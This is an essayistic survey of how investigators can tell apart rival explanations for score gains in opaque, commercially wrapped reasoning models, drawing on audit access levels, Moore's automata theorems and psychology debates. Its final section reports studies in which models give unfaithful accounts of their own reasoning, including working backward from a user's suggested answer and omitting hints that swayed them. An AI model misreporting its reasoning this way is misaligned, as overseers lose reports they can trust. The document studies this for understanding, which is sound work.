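# Explaining the behaviour of a black box inside a black box: which evidence can tell rival explanations apart

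## What it means for one black box to sit inside another

In engineering and the philosophy of science, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see, but not the process that connects them. Most current artificial intelligence fits this description. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give certain outputs for a given input, and why some models perform so well on new data. Companies that sell such a system as a service add a further obstacle, because customers see only what the company's software lets through. When a new version of the service scores higher on a test of mathematics or programming, several explanations can fit the improvement. Which ones an investigator can rule out depends on what the investigator can observe.

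### What the seller withholds and what nobody can yet read

The standard case here is a reasoning model that a company sells through an interface. A reasoning model is a chatbot program that writes out its working before it answers. The customer types a question (the prompt), or sends one from another program, and pays for the text that comes back.

The product is built around a neural network, which performs a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network multiplies those numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the new numbers to the next stage. (Engineers call each stage a layer, but these are unrelated to the two layers of opacity described here.) A large language model, the type of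 network behind chatbots, typically has billions of weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. The activations are the intermediate values the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every question. The last stage produces a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Training sets the network's weights, usually starting from random values. In pretraining, a program runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the token that follows, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The gradient is the set of numbers that gives this direction. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts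 at a problem rather than by copying text. A scoring rule rewards some attempts (in mathematics, for example, those whose final answer matches the known one), and training shifts the weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make reasoning models. The working that such a model writes before its final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

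Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the architecture, learning algorithm and training data, but typically don't decide the weights' final values, and to that extent don't determine how the system solves the problem. The trained network is therefore the inner layer of opacity. An engineer with access to every weight can rerun any calculation and still be unable to say what method it carries out. The reasoning trace doesn't remove this difficulty, because a model can also reason without writing anything down. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) distinguish reasoning inside the network from reasoning in written tokens, and measure the internal kind with a benchmark they built (a fixed set of 4,000 test questions).

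The outer layer is everything between an investigator and the network. It includes the paid interface, any reasoning trace the seller withholds, the undisclosed training data and reward rules, and the harness, which is the software that manages the model's memory, tools, retries and checks. A harness might run the network five times on one question, discard the answers that fail a check and show the customer a single reply. The arrangement can also change while the product keeps its name. In a comment on Schliesser's (2026) essay *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, a reader who works in operations research complains that changes to the training or the surrounding software can shift results without warning to users. This is one practitioner's complaint, not a measurement, but such changes could affect comparisons between scores taken months apart.

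"A black box within a black box" is a description of this arrangement, not an established technical term, but practitioners use similar words independently. In Enterprise AI World's *Tackling Explainability and Interpretability in Language Models*, for example, Blair Sammons of the firm Promevo speaks of one black box in how the model functions and another in "whatever this company has wrapped the LLM in". *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) explains that people use the black box metaphor both as a diagnosis (nobody knows how the thing works) and as a political criticism (opacity blocks public scrutiny). The diagnosis suits the inner layer and the criticism suits the outer one, so using one phrase for both can easily make a company's decision look like a limit of science.

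An organisation can face the inner layer with very little of the outer. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) describes black-box systems that government bodies typically developed and trained in-house for a single task, controlling both the data and the development. Those networks were also hard to read, but an official who wanted to know what had gone into one could ask colleagues.

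### Secrecy, complexity and who is asking

Later writers on opacity keep returning to the three sources of it that Burrell (2016) distinguishes in *How the machine thinks*: intentional corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they become useful. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, proprietary, or both.

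Rudin's main example shows that a model can be secret without being complicated. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, yet Rudin cites evidence that its formula is not complicated, and she reports that a three-rule model based only on age and the number of past crimes predicts equally well. Outsiders cannot inspect COMPAS because its owner will not disclose it. If a model is complicated but open, an investigator at least knows its input variables and its form, and can start to analyse it. A reasoning model sold through an interface is both secret and complicated. Rudin also points out that the owner of a proprietary model has a reason to make it complicated, because competitors could reverse-engineer a very simple one.

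The outer and inner boxes also call for different remedies. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone describes nH Predict, a tool the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company fought disclosure for years, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to hand over policies, training materials and records of its internal AI review board. Ordinary legal procedure opened that outer box without anyone having to interpret a network. Cofone concludes that algorithmic opacity "isn't a fact about technology". That may well be right for nH Predict, but it goes too far as a general claim, since Cofone also grants that engineers often cannot say why a large language model produced a specific output. In those cases a court order cannot produce the explanation, because the company does not have it either.

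Some researchers deny that the inner box exists. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) call describing engineered networks as black boxes "inappropriate at best", because people designed and built them and therefore know their mechanistic structure. The abstract of AI3SD's talk *Interpreting opacity* presents it as a puzzle that leading designers still describe these networks as opaque even though we know everything that goes on within them.

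A definition from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who worked on computer simulation, resolves much of the puzzle. He calls a system epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Zednik, who quotes this definition, takes the epistemically relevant elements to be those the person could cite to explain an output. The weights may be the wrong elements to cite. Researchers have found that many deep networks learn representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual weights, and explaining why a network solved a hard problem probably requires knowing about these representations. Guest and her co-authors are therefore right about the arithmetic, but a person can know all of it and still lack the explanation.

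Humphreys's definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time. The same product can therefore be opaque to a customer and much less so to the seller's engineers, and its opacity can shrink over time. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, for elements that a person cannot come to know at all. But Zednik stresses that the "cannot" here is practical and depends on time, money and computing power, so better techniques can make more elements knowable.

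Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, credit the philosopher Anders Søgaard with separating inference opacity (why does the network give this output for this input?) from training opacity (why did the weights take these values, given the training data?). An improvement between two versions of a product raises both questions, since one can ask what the newer version does differently and what in its making caused the difference.

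### How much an investigator can reach

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access an outside examiner can have.

| Access | What the examiner holds | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the examiner's choice, and the outputs | Test sets; searches for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal values as well, such as output probabilities or certain activations | Searches guided by those values |
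| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | Study of the mechanism; interventions, meaning deliberate changes to one part to see what depends on it |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, results of internal tests | Checks on the data and the method of development |

Having one of these kinds of access does not necessarily mean having another. A model's weights do not include a list of the texts it was trained on, and someone with the training records may be unable to run the model. White-box work also does not require the weights to be published. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the examiner can run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights.

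They give several reasons not to audit by query alone. There are too many possible inputs to test, so examiners must guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. They cannot study components separately, so the effect of an output filter looks like a property of the network. Results also depend on how examiners phrase the inputs. A developer who knows the tests can change the system's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Explanations obtained from outside, including a model's own justifications of its decisions, often don't match the process that produced the output. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the system in general.

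They illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations and look for pandering, but finding none shows little. An auditor with access to the model's activations can train a classifier, a small sorting program, to use them to tell whether the user came across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier could tell, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

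Google took the opposing view in 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act. Casper and colleagues quote its claim that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and they call the claim unsubstantiated. Doboszewski and Elder defend a more careful version. They argue that scientists can establish that an opaque method is reliable without opening it, provided that independent methods check its results. This seems right, but it concerns reliability rather than explanation. Good checks can show that a newer system is more accurate than an older one without showing why.

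Casper and colleagues wrote about audits for harm, where a single bad output can settle the matter. Explaining an improvement is harder in one respect, because all the candidate explanations predict good outputs. The outsiders who argued over what lay behind o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had mostly black-box access and ran into this problem. White-box access does not guarantee an answer either. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading a network's internals are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large networks remains an open challenge.

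### Six explanations of the same gain

"How does this system work?" is too broad a question for most evidence to help answer. It is easier to explain why system B scores higher than system A, where A and B may be rival products or two versions of the same one. The explanation can ignore whatever the two systems have in common and only has to account for the performance gain, which is the difference between their scores. Six rival explanations cover most of what people propose.

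1. A newly learned procedure. Training gave B a method that A lacked, for instance a way of checking a candidate answer against the conditions of the problem, and the method works on problems unlike those in the training data.
2. Elicitation. A already had the ability and seldom used it. Training, or a better prompt, drew it out in B and taught nothing new.
3. Retrieval of similar training examples. B's training data held many problems close to the ones in the test, and B adapts the stored solutions. On problems of an unfamiliar kind the advantage should fade.
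4. Extra computation. B writes a longer reasoning trace or makes more attempts per question. With the same allowance, A might do as well.
5. The harness. B's surrounding software supplies a calculator, a memory or an answer checker, and A's network would improve too if someone placed it inside the same software.
6. Leaked test material or faulty scoring. The test questions found their way into B's training data, or the scoring program accepts wrong answers. The gain in score then exceeds any gain in ability, and there may be no gain in ability at all.

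The same score can have several explanations. Suppose that A has an even chance on each of 100 questions and scores about 50, while B scores 75. Training may have raised the chance of a correct answer to three quarters. Or B may contain A's network unchanged, in a harness with a perfect checker that triggers a second attempt after every wrong answer. The second attempt would correct about half of the 50 failures, raising the score to about 75. Or the answers to half of the questions may have leaked, so that B got those 50 right and about 25 of the others. Or the scoring program may pass half of all wrong answers, adding about 25 to a true score of 50.

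The six explanations can also combine, and in commercial products they very likely do. They are rivals in the sense that they cannot all be the main cause. Two of them partly overlap, since the second attempt in the example is extra computation triggered by a harness. An experimenter can separate those two by fixing the amount of computation and changing the software, or the other way round, but only with enough control over the product.

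### What "unprovable" can mean

People discussing such products sometimes say that nobody can prove where a gain came from or probe the system. This can mean any of three things, which call for very different responses.

There may be no possible evidence that could decide between two explanations. For that to be so, they would have to agree about every output, every activation, every fact of the training history and the result of every intervention. Explanations that agree on all of this may differ only in wording. This problem can arise when asking whether a network has learned a procedure or retrieves stored solutions. If a network stores thousands of small solution patterns and combines them in new ways, whether that counts as a procedure could depend on how we define the word rather than on how the network works.

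One black box sitting inside another may mean that the available access is not enough to tell rival explanations apart. Rudin's discussion of COMPAS gives a clear example. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the tool's outputs, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin replies that a model can reproduce another model's predictions almost perfectly while using completely different features. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS might use them without using race directly. The outputs ProPublica had were consistent with both accounts, but anyone allowed to read the formula could check which was true. Disputes over leaked test questions are often similar, because the deciding evidence is in training data that the seller holds and the critic does not.

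Or it may mean only that nobody has run the test. In the invented example, an investigator who can still send questions to A could ask it the same 100 questions several more times. If A fails the same 50 on every run, it never had an even chance on each question, so a second attempt by the same network would not correct any of the failures, and the retry explanation is ruled out. The test requires only an ordinary account, without access to the weights or training data or special permission from the seller.

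## What theory says can be learned from inputs and outputs

Outsiders often have only an ordinary account, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. Mathematicians, cyberneticians and psychologists worked out much of what such access can establish long before language models existed. Some of their results prove that certain questions cannot be answered from inputs and outputs alone. But each proof rests on conditions, and an investigator who can change those conditions can often get an answer.

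### Two mechanisms with the same outputs

Two mechanisms are observationally equivalent if no observation of a stated kind can distinguish them. The kind matters because mechanisms that look the same with one instrument may be easy to distinguish with another. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) gives the example of an observer carrying a Geiger counter. The counter typically shows 3 counts per second both at one metre from a certain cobalt source and at two metres from a caesium source four times as active. The observer cannot tell from the counter alone which source is in the room, but might be able to by also recording direction or distance walked.

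By the usual standard, given in a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, two machines are equivalent if and only if they produce identical outputs for every sequence of inputs. Equivalent machines can still work differently inside. For example, exclusive-or takes two inputs, A and B, that are each 0 or 1, and returns 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. Two different circuits can compute it. Circuit 1 computes "A and not B" and "B and not A", and returns 1 if either is true. Circuit 2 computes "A or B" and "A and B", and returns 1 if the first is true and the second is false.

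| A | B | Circuit 1: A and not B | Circuit 1: B and not A | Circuit 2: A or B | Circuit 2: A and B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are only four possible inputs, so a tester can try them all, and the circuits agree every time. Further queries would add nothing. Now suppose the tester can read the two intermediate values but doesn't know which wire is which. On (0,0) both circuits show two 0s, and on (0,1) and (1,0) both show one 0 and one 1. Only (1,1) separates them, with two 0s in circuit 1 and two 1s in circuit 2. So the tester has to look inside and also has to pick the right input. An intervention works too: if the tester sends in (1,1) and holds the "B and not A" wire of circuit 1 and the "A and B" wire of circuit 2 at 0, circuit 1 returns 0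 and circuit 2 returns 1. (In large networks even full access to the weights can leave several explanations standing.)

A stored table of the four answers would be a third mechanism with the same outputs. With only four inputs, no amount of querying can show whether a system uses a learned procedure or retrieves stored answers. More inputs can help. A complete table of products of ten-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ rows, far more than a network with some billions of weights could hold. If a network correctly multiplies randomly chosen ten-digit numbers, that is good evidence against a complete table, though the inference also needs an assumption about storage. It doesn't rule out a network that stores small fragments of multiplication and combines them.

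### Which layer did the work

A commercial product also raises the question of how the work divides between the network and the software around it. Let g be the inner system and h the wrapper that processes its result, so that the customer sees h(g(x)). Let T be any invertible transformation, meaning one that a second transformation, T⁻¹, can undo exactly. Then

h(g(x)) = (h∘T⁻¹)((T∘g)(x)),

where the small circle means "apply the function on the right, then the one on the left". The right-hand side describes a different product, whose inner system does T in addition to its old work and whose wrapper undoes T before carrying on. Its outputs are exactly the same.

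A product might return 3x + 1 by having the inner system multiply x by 3 and the wrapper add 1, so that an input of 4 becomes 12 inside and 13 outside. If T is "add 1", the inner system produces 13 and the wrapper passes it on unchanged. If T is "divide by 3", the inner system passes on the 4 and the wrapper does all the arithmetic. A customer who sees only that 4 gives 13 cannot tell how the layers divide the arithmetic.

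*Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2016) makes a more general version of this point about physical systems. Moving the boundary between two components on paper does not change how the whole behaves, so an observer who interacts only with the whole cannot find the boundary. The formula covers a wrapper that handles a single result once, and a harness that calls a network several times allows even more ways to divide the work.

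However, the formula describes only which outputs go with which inputs, not whether a real component could do the job assigned to it. If a wrapper consists of a few hundred lines of known code, investigators can reasonably dismiss an explanation in which it solves olympiad problems unaided. The ambiguity also disappears if they can read g(x) at the boundary, or put the same wrapper around a different network and compare the results. Both methods get past the outer black box without requiring anyone to understand the weights.

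### Moore's machines

Edward Moore, whose primary interest was reverse engineering, studied the general problem in 1956 using finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states. A fixed rule determines the machine's next state from its current state and the input, and the experimenter sees an output. Unlike the circuits above, which have no memory, such a machine can respond differently to the same input depending on what came before.

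An MIT OpenCourseWare example illustrates the difficulty with a lamp and two buttons. An experimenter presses the buttons in various orders for an hour, and each time button 0 turns the light off and button 1 turns it on. A machine with two states is the obvious explanation, but a larger machine could behave identically until someone presses button 1 four times in a row, which the experimenter may never have done.

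Moore proved that this problem is general. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that a further experiment could distinguish from the first. As Fields presents the proof, any finite record of transitions could be the complete rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one, and nothing in the record shows which. Observation can therefore put a lower bound on the number of states a machine has, but not an upper bound. In his later paper, Fields gives the example of a box containing a clock that counts to some large number and then switches on entirely different behaviour.

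Fields also restates the theorem to say that no finite record can prove that all its entries came from the same system. It is often reasonable to assume that they did, but the assumption would be false for a commercial service that changed its software while keeping its name.

The theorem concerns machines that differ somewhere in their behaviour, so some test would separate any two named candidates, even if the experimenter hasn't found it yet. The theorem is also about a "completely unknown machine", in Moore's phrase. If the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states and can reset the machine to its starting state, the problem becomes solvable. As the MIT lecture explains, if a machine has at most K states, every reachable state is fewer than K steps from the start, so trying all sequences of K inputs will visit them all.

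The experimenter must be able to tell the states apart as well as visit them. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Automata, experiments with*, if a machine has r states that all behave differently, any two of them can be distinguished with r − 1 inputs, and no smaller number is always enough. Two candidate machines with at most K states each can be treated as halves of a single machine with at most 2K states, so if they differ at all, some sequence of 2K − 1 inputs will show it. Suppose the lamp's maker guarantees that it has no more than five states, which leaves room for a counter up to four. The experimenter then has to try all 2⁹ = 512 sequences of nine presses, after which only one pattern of behaviour remains possible.

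What remains is one pattern of behaviour, not one mechanism. The exclusive-or circuits would both survive any such test.

The number of sequences to test also grows very quickly with the number of states. Connecting two machines in series, so that the outputs of one are the inputs of the other, can multiply their numbers of states. If a wrapper with ten states surrounds the five-state lamp, the combination may have 50, and the exhaustive test grows from 512 sequences to 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. A language model also has a bound in principle, but it is too large to be of practical use to a tester. If the model accepts at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are around 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different inputs of full length.

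These are worst cases, and typical machines can be far easier. Sometimes an experimenter knows the machine's rule and only has to tell which of two possible states it started in. For almost all machines with r states, m possible inputs and p possible outputs, this takes a sequence of at most log_m log_p r + 4 inputs, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics. For a million states with two inputs and two outputs, the formula gives about eight, against a worst-case bound of 999,999. According to the same article, no algorithm can identify every machine with an unknown number of states, but a great part of them can be identified. However, "almost all" refers to machines picked at random. A trained network or a commercial harness is nothing like a random machine, and a designer might build in the rare special cases.

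Moore found another obstacle, which arises even when the experimenter knows the machine's complete rule and is trying to work out which state a single copy started in. *Finite automata models of quantized systems* describes this task. The following machine has four states and a light.

| State | Light | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Off | 1 | 3 |
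| 3 | Off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | On | 2 | 2 |

If the light is off, the state is 1, 2 or 3. Pressing button 0 sends both state 1 and state 3 to state 4, and after that no experiment can recover which it was. Pressing button 1 likewise sends states 1 and 2 to a single state. Either first press can therefore destroy the information the experimenter wanted. With two copies in the same state, the experimenter can press 0 on one and 1 on the other, and the two lights together identify the starting state. The ability to reset or copy a system is therefore a form of access in its own right. Chatbot customers usually have something close to this ability, since a new conversation begins with the same weights and none of the old text, but they lose some of it when a product carries memories from one conversation to the next.

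### Boxes inside boxes

Moore was thinking of an unknown device on a bench. In the same year, W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), took a broader view. As Fields quotes him, the theory of the black box is "merely the theory of real objects or systems", once one considers what information an observer gets from the object and how. Fields gives the example of a laptop. Opening the case reveals sealed components, each designed so that another part with the same input-output behaviour can replace it. Opening a component reveals more components. The investigation stops at some point, and the remaining parts are still black boxes.

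Ranulph Glanville, also a cybernetician, developed this into an argument about explanation. According to *Pask at the Centre* (2023), people usually say that a box has become white once they have deduced a mechanism from its behaviour and confirmed it by repetition and prediction. But the observer supplies the mechanism, so Glanville (1982), in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes*, treats the two colours as conditions of the observer: a box is black when the observer does not know what is going on inside, and white when he believes he does. Glanville concludes that opening the white box reveals more boxes that need explaining. Glanville (2017), in *Darkening the Black Box*, restates this, describing each black box as potentially made up of further black boxes and their observers. He calls whitening illusory because consistent behaviour so far does not guarantee consistent behaviour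 in future.

The last point is sound and close to Moore's theorem. But an explanation needs only as much detail as the question requires, so the regress is less damaging than it looks. Someone who wants to know which exclusive-or circuit is on the bench can find out by reading the intermediate values, without asking how a transistor conducts. An engineer comparing two versions of a network can likewise take multiplication and addition for granted.

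The subtitle of *Mind and Machine* (2020) reverses Glanville's claim, placing at least two white boxes at the centre of every black box. The paper also distinguishes the engineer's black box, which someone can open, from one whose operations an observer must infer by interacting with it. The company that owns a reasoning model can open it, but a customer can only interact with it. An argument about boxes that nobody can open therefore doesn't apply to the company's own investigators.

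### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they could question people and time their responses but could hardly look inside their minds. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object at different angles, they take longer when the difference in angle is larger. Some psychologists concluded that people rotate something like a picture in the mind. Others disagreed, holding that the mind stores descriptions, which are closer to sentences than to pictures. Descriptions could also produce the longer times if the mind updated a recorded angle in small steps of equal duration.

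In *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), John R. Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not decide between rival theories of mental imagery. His reasoning has the same form as the formula for wrappers. Suppose one theory posits a representation and a process that acts on it. A rival can translate the representation into its own format by some invertible T, and replace the process with one that undoes T, applies the original process and applies T again. Both theories then predict the same responses. A theorist can therefore test only a representation and a process together, because a change in either can compensate for a change in the other. Anderson allowed that decisive physiological evidence could settle the matter.

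Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn published separate critiques in 1979, arguing mainly that Anderson's construction proves less than he claimed. Matching another theory's answers is a weak form of equivalence, and a theory of the mind should also get the steps right. Translating back and forth ought to take time and effort, so the imitation should be slower, or slow in different places, unless its author assumes that the extra steps take no time or effort. Pylyshyn also wanted theorists to commit to a single set of basic mental operations for all tasks, so that nobody could adjust the process to fit each result. Anderson's algebra still holds, but these objections show that the rival theory needs additional assumptions about its translation, which other experiments can test.

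James Townsend studied whether response times can distinguish serial from parallel processing. In a typical experiment, a person memorises a few digits, sees another digit and reports whether it was among them. Response times rise in a roughly straight line with the number of digits memorised. Many psychologists took this to mean that people check the digits one after another (serial processing), but parallel processing can produce the same line. Suppose the mind works on all n digits at once and shares a fixed total capacity among those still unfinished. If the finishing times are exponentially distributed, the average time from one finish to the next stays the same, so n digits take on average n times as long as one.

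In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990), Townsend argued that psychologists can and should distinguish serial from parallel processing, and that many experiments had used designs too weak to do so. A stronger design varies the difficulty of each item separately. Suppose each of two items takes 200 milliseconds when easy and 400 when hard, and the person must finish both. A serial process takes 400 milliseconds when both are easy, 600 when one is hard and 800 when both are hard. A parallel process with enough capacity for both takes 200, 400 and 400 milliseconds, because it works on the items at the same time, so a second hard item adds no time. This inference assumes that making one item harder doesn't change how long the other takes, which may not hold if the items share capacity.

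Investigators broke these ties either by observing something more, such as an intermediate value, a response time or a second copy of the machine, or by assuming something more, such as a limit on the number of states or a fixed set of basic operations. Observing more is usually better when it is possible, because a false assumption can rule out the true explanation without any sign of the error. Accepting a seller's claim that its wrapper only formats the answer would break the tie between network and harness by assumption, so the conclusion would be only as reliable as the claim.

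### Watching against asking

An investigator may fail to find the answer even when the evidence could identify it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as investigators on three kinds of black box whose contents the researchers knew: 100 small programs that operate on lists of numbers, 46 rules that generate strings of letters, and an equation from economics that determines which of two baskets of goods is preferred. All were deterministic and free of noise.

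In the passive condition, the investigator (mainly GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024) received between 2 and 100 random examples and had to describe what was in the box. In the active condition, it started with 10 examples and then had up to 50 rounds in which it could choose an input or test a prediction. For comparison, the team ran Bayesian algorithms on the same data. These algorithms start with a set of candidate rules, give each a starting probability (typically higher for simpler rules), and update the probabilities as examples arrive.

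GPT-4o's passive performance peaked at about 10 examples and then stayed flat up to 100, while the Bayesian algorithms kept improving. The additional examples therefore contained usable information that GPT-4o failed to extract. However, the algorithms had a large advantage because the true rule was assumed to be in the space they searched. Like Moore's limit on the number of states, that assumption restricts the possible explanations in advance, and nobody investigating a commercial product can rely on it.

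Choosing queries improved GPT-4o's results on all three kinds of box. For the string rules, one reason is that the box produced only valid strings in the passive condition, so an investigator never saw a string that the rule forbade. One rule required some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o at first supposed that the numbers of As and Bs could vary independently. It then asked about ABBBCCCC and ABCCCC, learned that the box could generate neither, and corrected its description.

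Better data is only part of the explanation. Geng and colleagues gave a fresh run of GPT-4o the queries and answers that an earlier run had collected, and it did worse than the run that had chosen them. The Bayesian algorithms did not consistently benefit from the chosen queries. The researchers conclude that the model gained partly from testing and revising its own hypotheses. This seems plausible, but the fresh run also lacked the written analysis that had accompanied the queries, so the comparison does not separate the effect of choosing the queries from the effect of that analysis.

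People examined 20 bad answers for each kind of box. They classed 17 of those about programs as overcomplicated, meaning that the model had proposed structure the data didn't require, while 16 of those about the equation had overlooked information in the examples. The scores for programs need some caution because another language model awarded them by comparing descriptions. Half of the marks depended on whether the proposed program handled its variables in the same way as the real one, and the other half on whether it was the simplest version. A description that gave every output correctly but computed it differently could therefore lose marks for a difference that no query could have revealed. The models tested are also well behind those of 2026, so the flat curve after ten examples doesn't establish a limit on how well language models can investigate a black box.

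## What the system says about how it solved a problem

It is easy to ask a chatbot how it reached an answer. The reply comes in ordinary language and may describe a method that nobody had thought to test. A reasoning model's trace also looks like a record of its work. Both are self-reports, which can give an investigator good ideas about how a system works but are much weaker evidence that those ideas are correct.

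Some older programs could explain themselves reliably. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that worked from written rules and had its own explanation system. MYCIN could list the rules that had produced its conclusion. A language model keeps no such list. When a customer asks for an explanation, the network generates one the same way it generated the answer.

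Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a language model's explanation of its answer is an output like any other, with no special authority about that answer. He cites the New York lawyers who submitted a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were.

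Ordinary training does little to make such explanations accurate. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting what people wrote, so a network asked how to do a sum tends to produce what a person would write. Reinforcement learning typically rewards a correct final answer. Neither compares the explanation with the network's activations. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces, meaning traces that report what actually influenced the answer.

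Sarkar goes further and says that a model's explanation cannot reflect the process behind its answer if the model has no access to information about that process. This is true, but whether the model has access needs to be tested by experiment. While writing an explanation, the model can use the activations it computed for the earlier text as well as the text itself, so some information about the process could still be available.

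### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation of its calculation with the calculation itself. They traced how internal features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. A feature here is a pattern of activity that researchers can match to a property of the text, such as a number ending in 6.

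The model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. On one path, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path dealt only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and the model appears to have memorised this as one entry in a table of one-digit sums. Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95.

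The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is a correct method that schools teach, but the tracing found no sign that the model had used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, whereas it had to learn to do arithmetic directly, without that guide.

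Someone who trusted the reply would conclude that the model had learned a general procedure for addition. The researchers instead found a mixture of estimation and stored facts, which lies somewhere between a learned procedure and retrieval. The self-report suggested one of these rival explanations but provided no evidence for it.

Anthropic says that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even on short prompts, so it could have missed a carrying step. But an intervention supports the account of the last digit. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, where the year depended on a sum of that form. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the account implies.

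An outsider could also have treated the reply as a hypothesis and tested it on sums hard enough to cause mistakes, since the pattern of errors would be better evidence than the model's description. A procedure that sometimes skips a carry makes mistakes only in sums that need one, and its wrong answers are ten too low. A procedure that combines an estimate with a correct last digit should sometimes give answers that are ten too high when the estimate is poor, and should also make mistakes in sums that need no carry.

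In this example the explanation came after the answer, so it cannot have helped produce the answer. A reasoning trace comes first and might have helped, though whether its content contributes is a separate question. Traces can also mislead. Anthropic's researchers asked the same model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8. The researchers looked inside the network and found that the model had obtained 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When they suggested a different answer, the working changed to reach that answer instead.

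### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers needed access to the network's internals to show that the model had worked backwards. Anyone with a user account that shows the trace can look for the same kind of behaviour with a hint experiment. The experimenter asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter can check whether the trace mentions the hint.

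*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two earlier studies. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features shifted language models' answers on a range of tasks, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two reasoning models with six types of hint on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a customer shouldn't take detailed working as a sign that a trace is faithful.

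Young repeated the design with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, one of the five text hints apparently changed the answer. The sixth hint only reordered the options and seldom changed the answer. Young measured disclosure in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, judged whether the reasoning in each trace depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched the traces for telltale words, such as "professor", and counted any match as disclosure. A panel of three other models then voted on the traces without a match.

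| What the hint told the model | Disclosure, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
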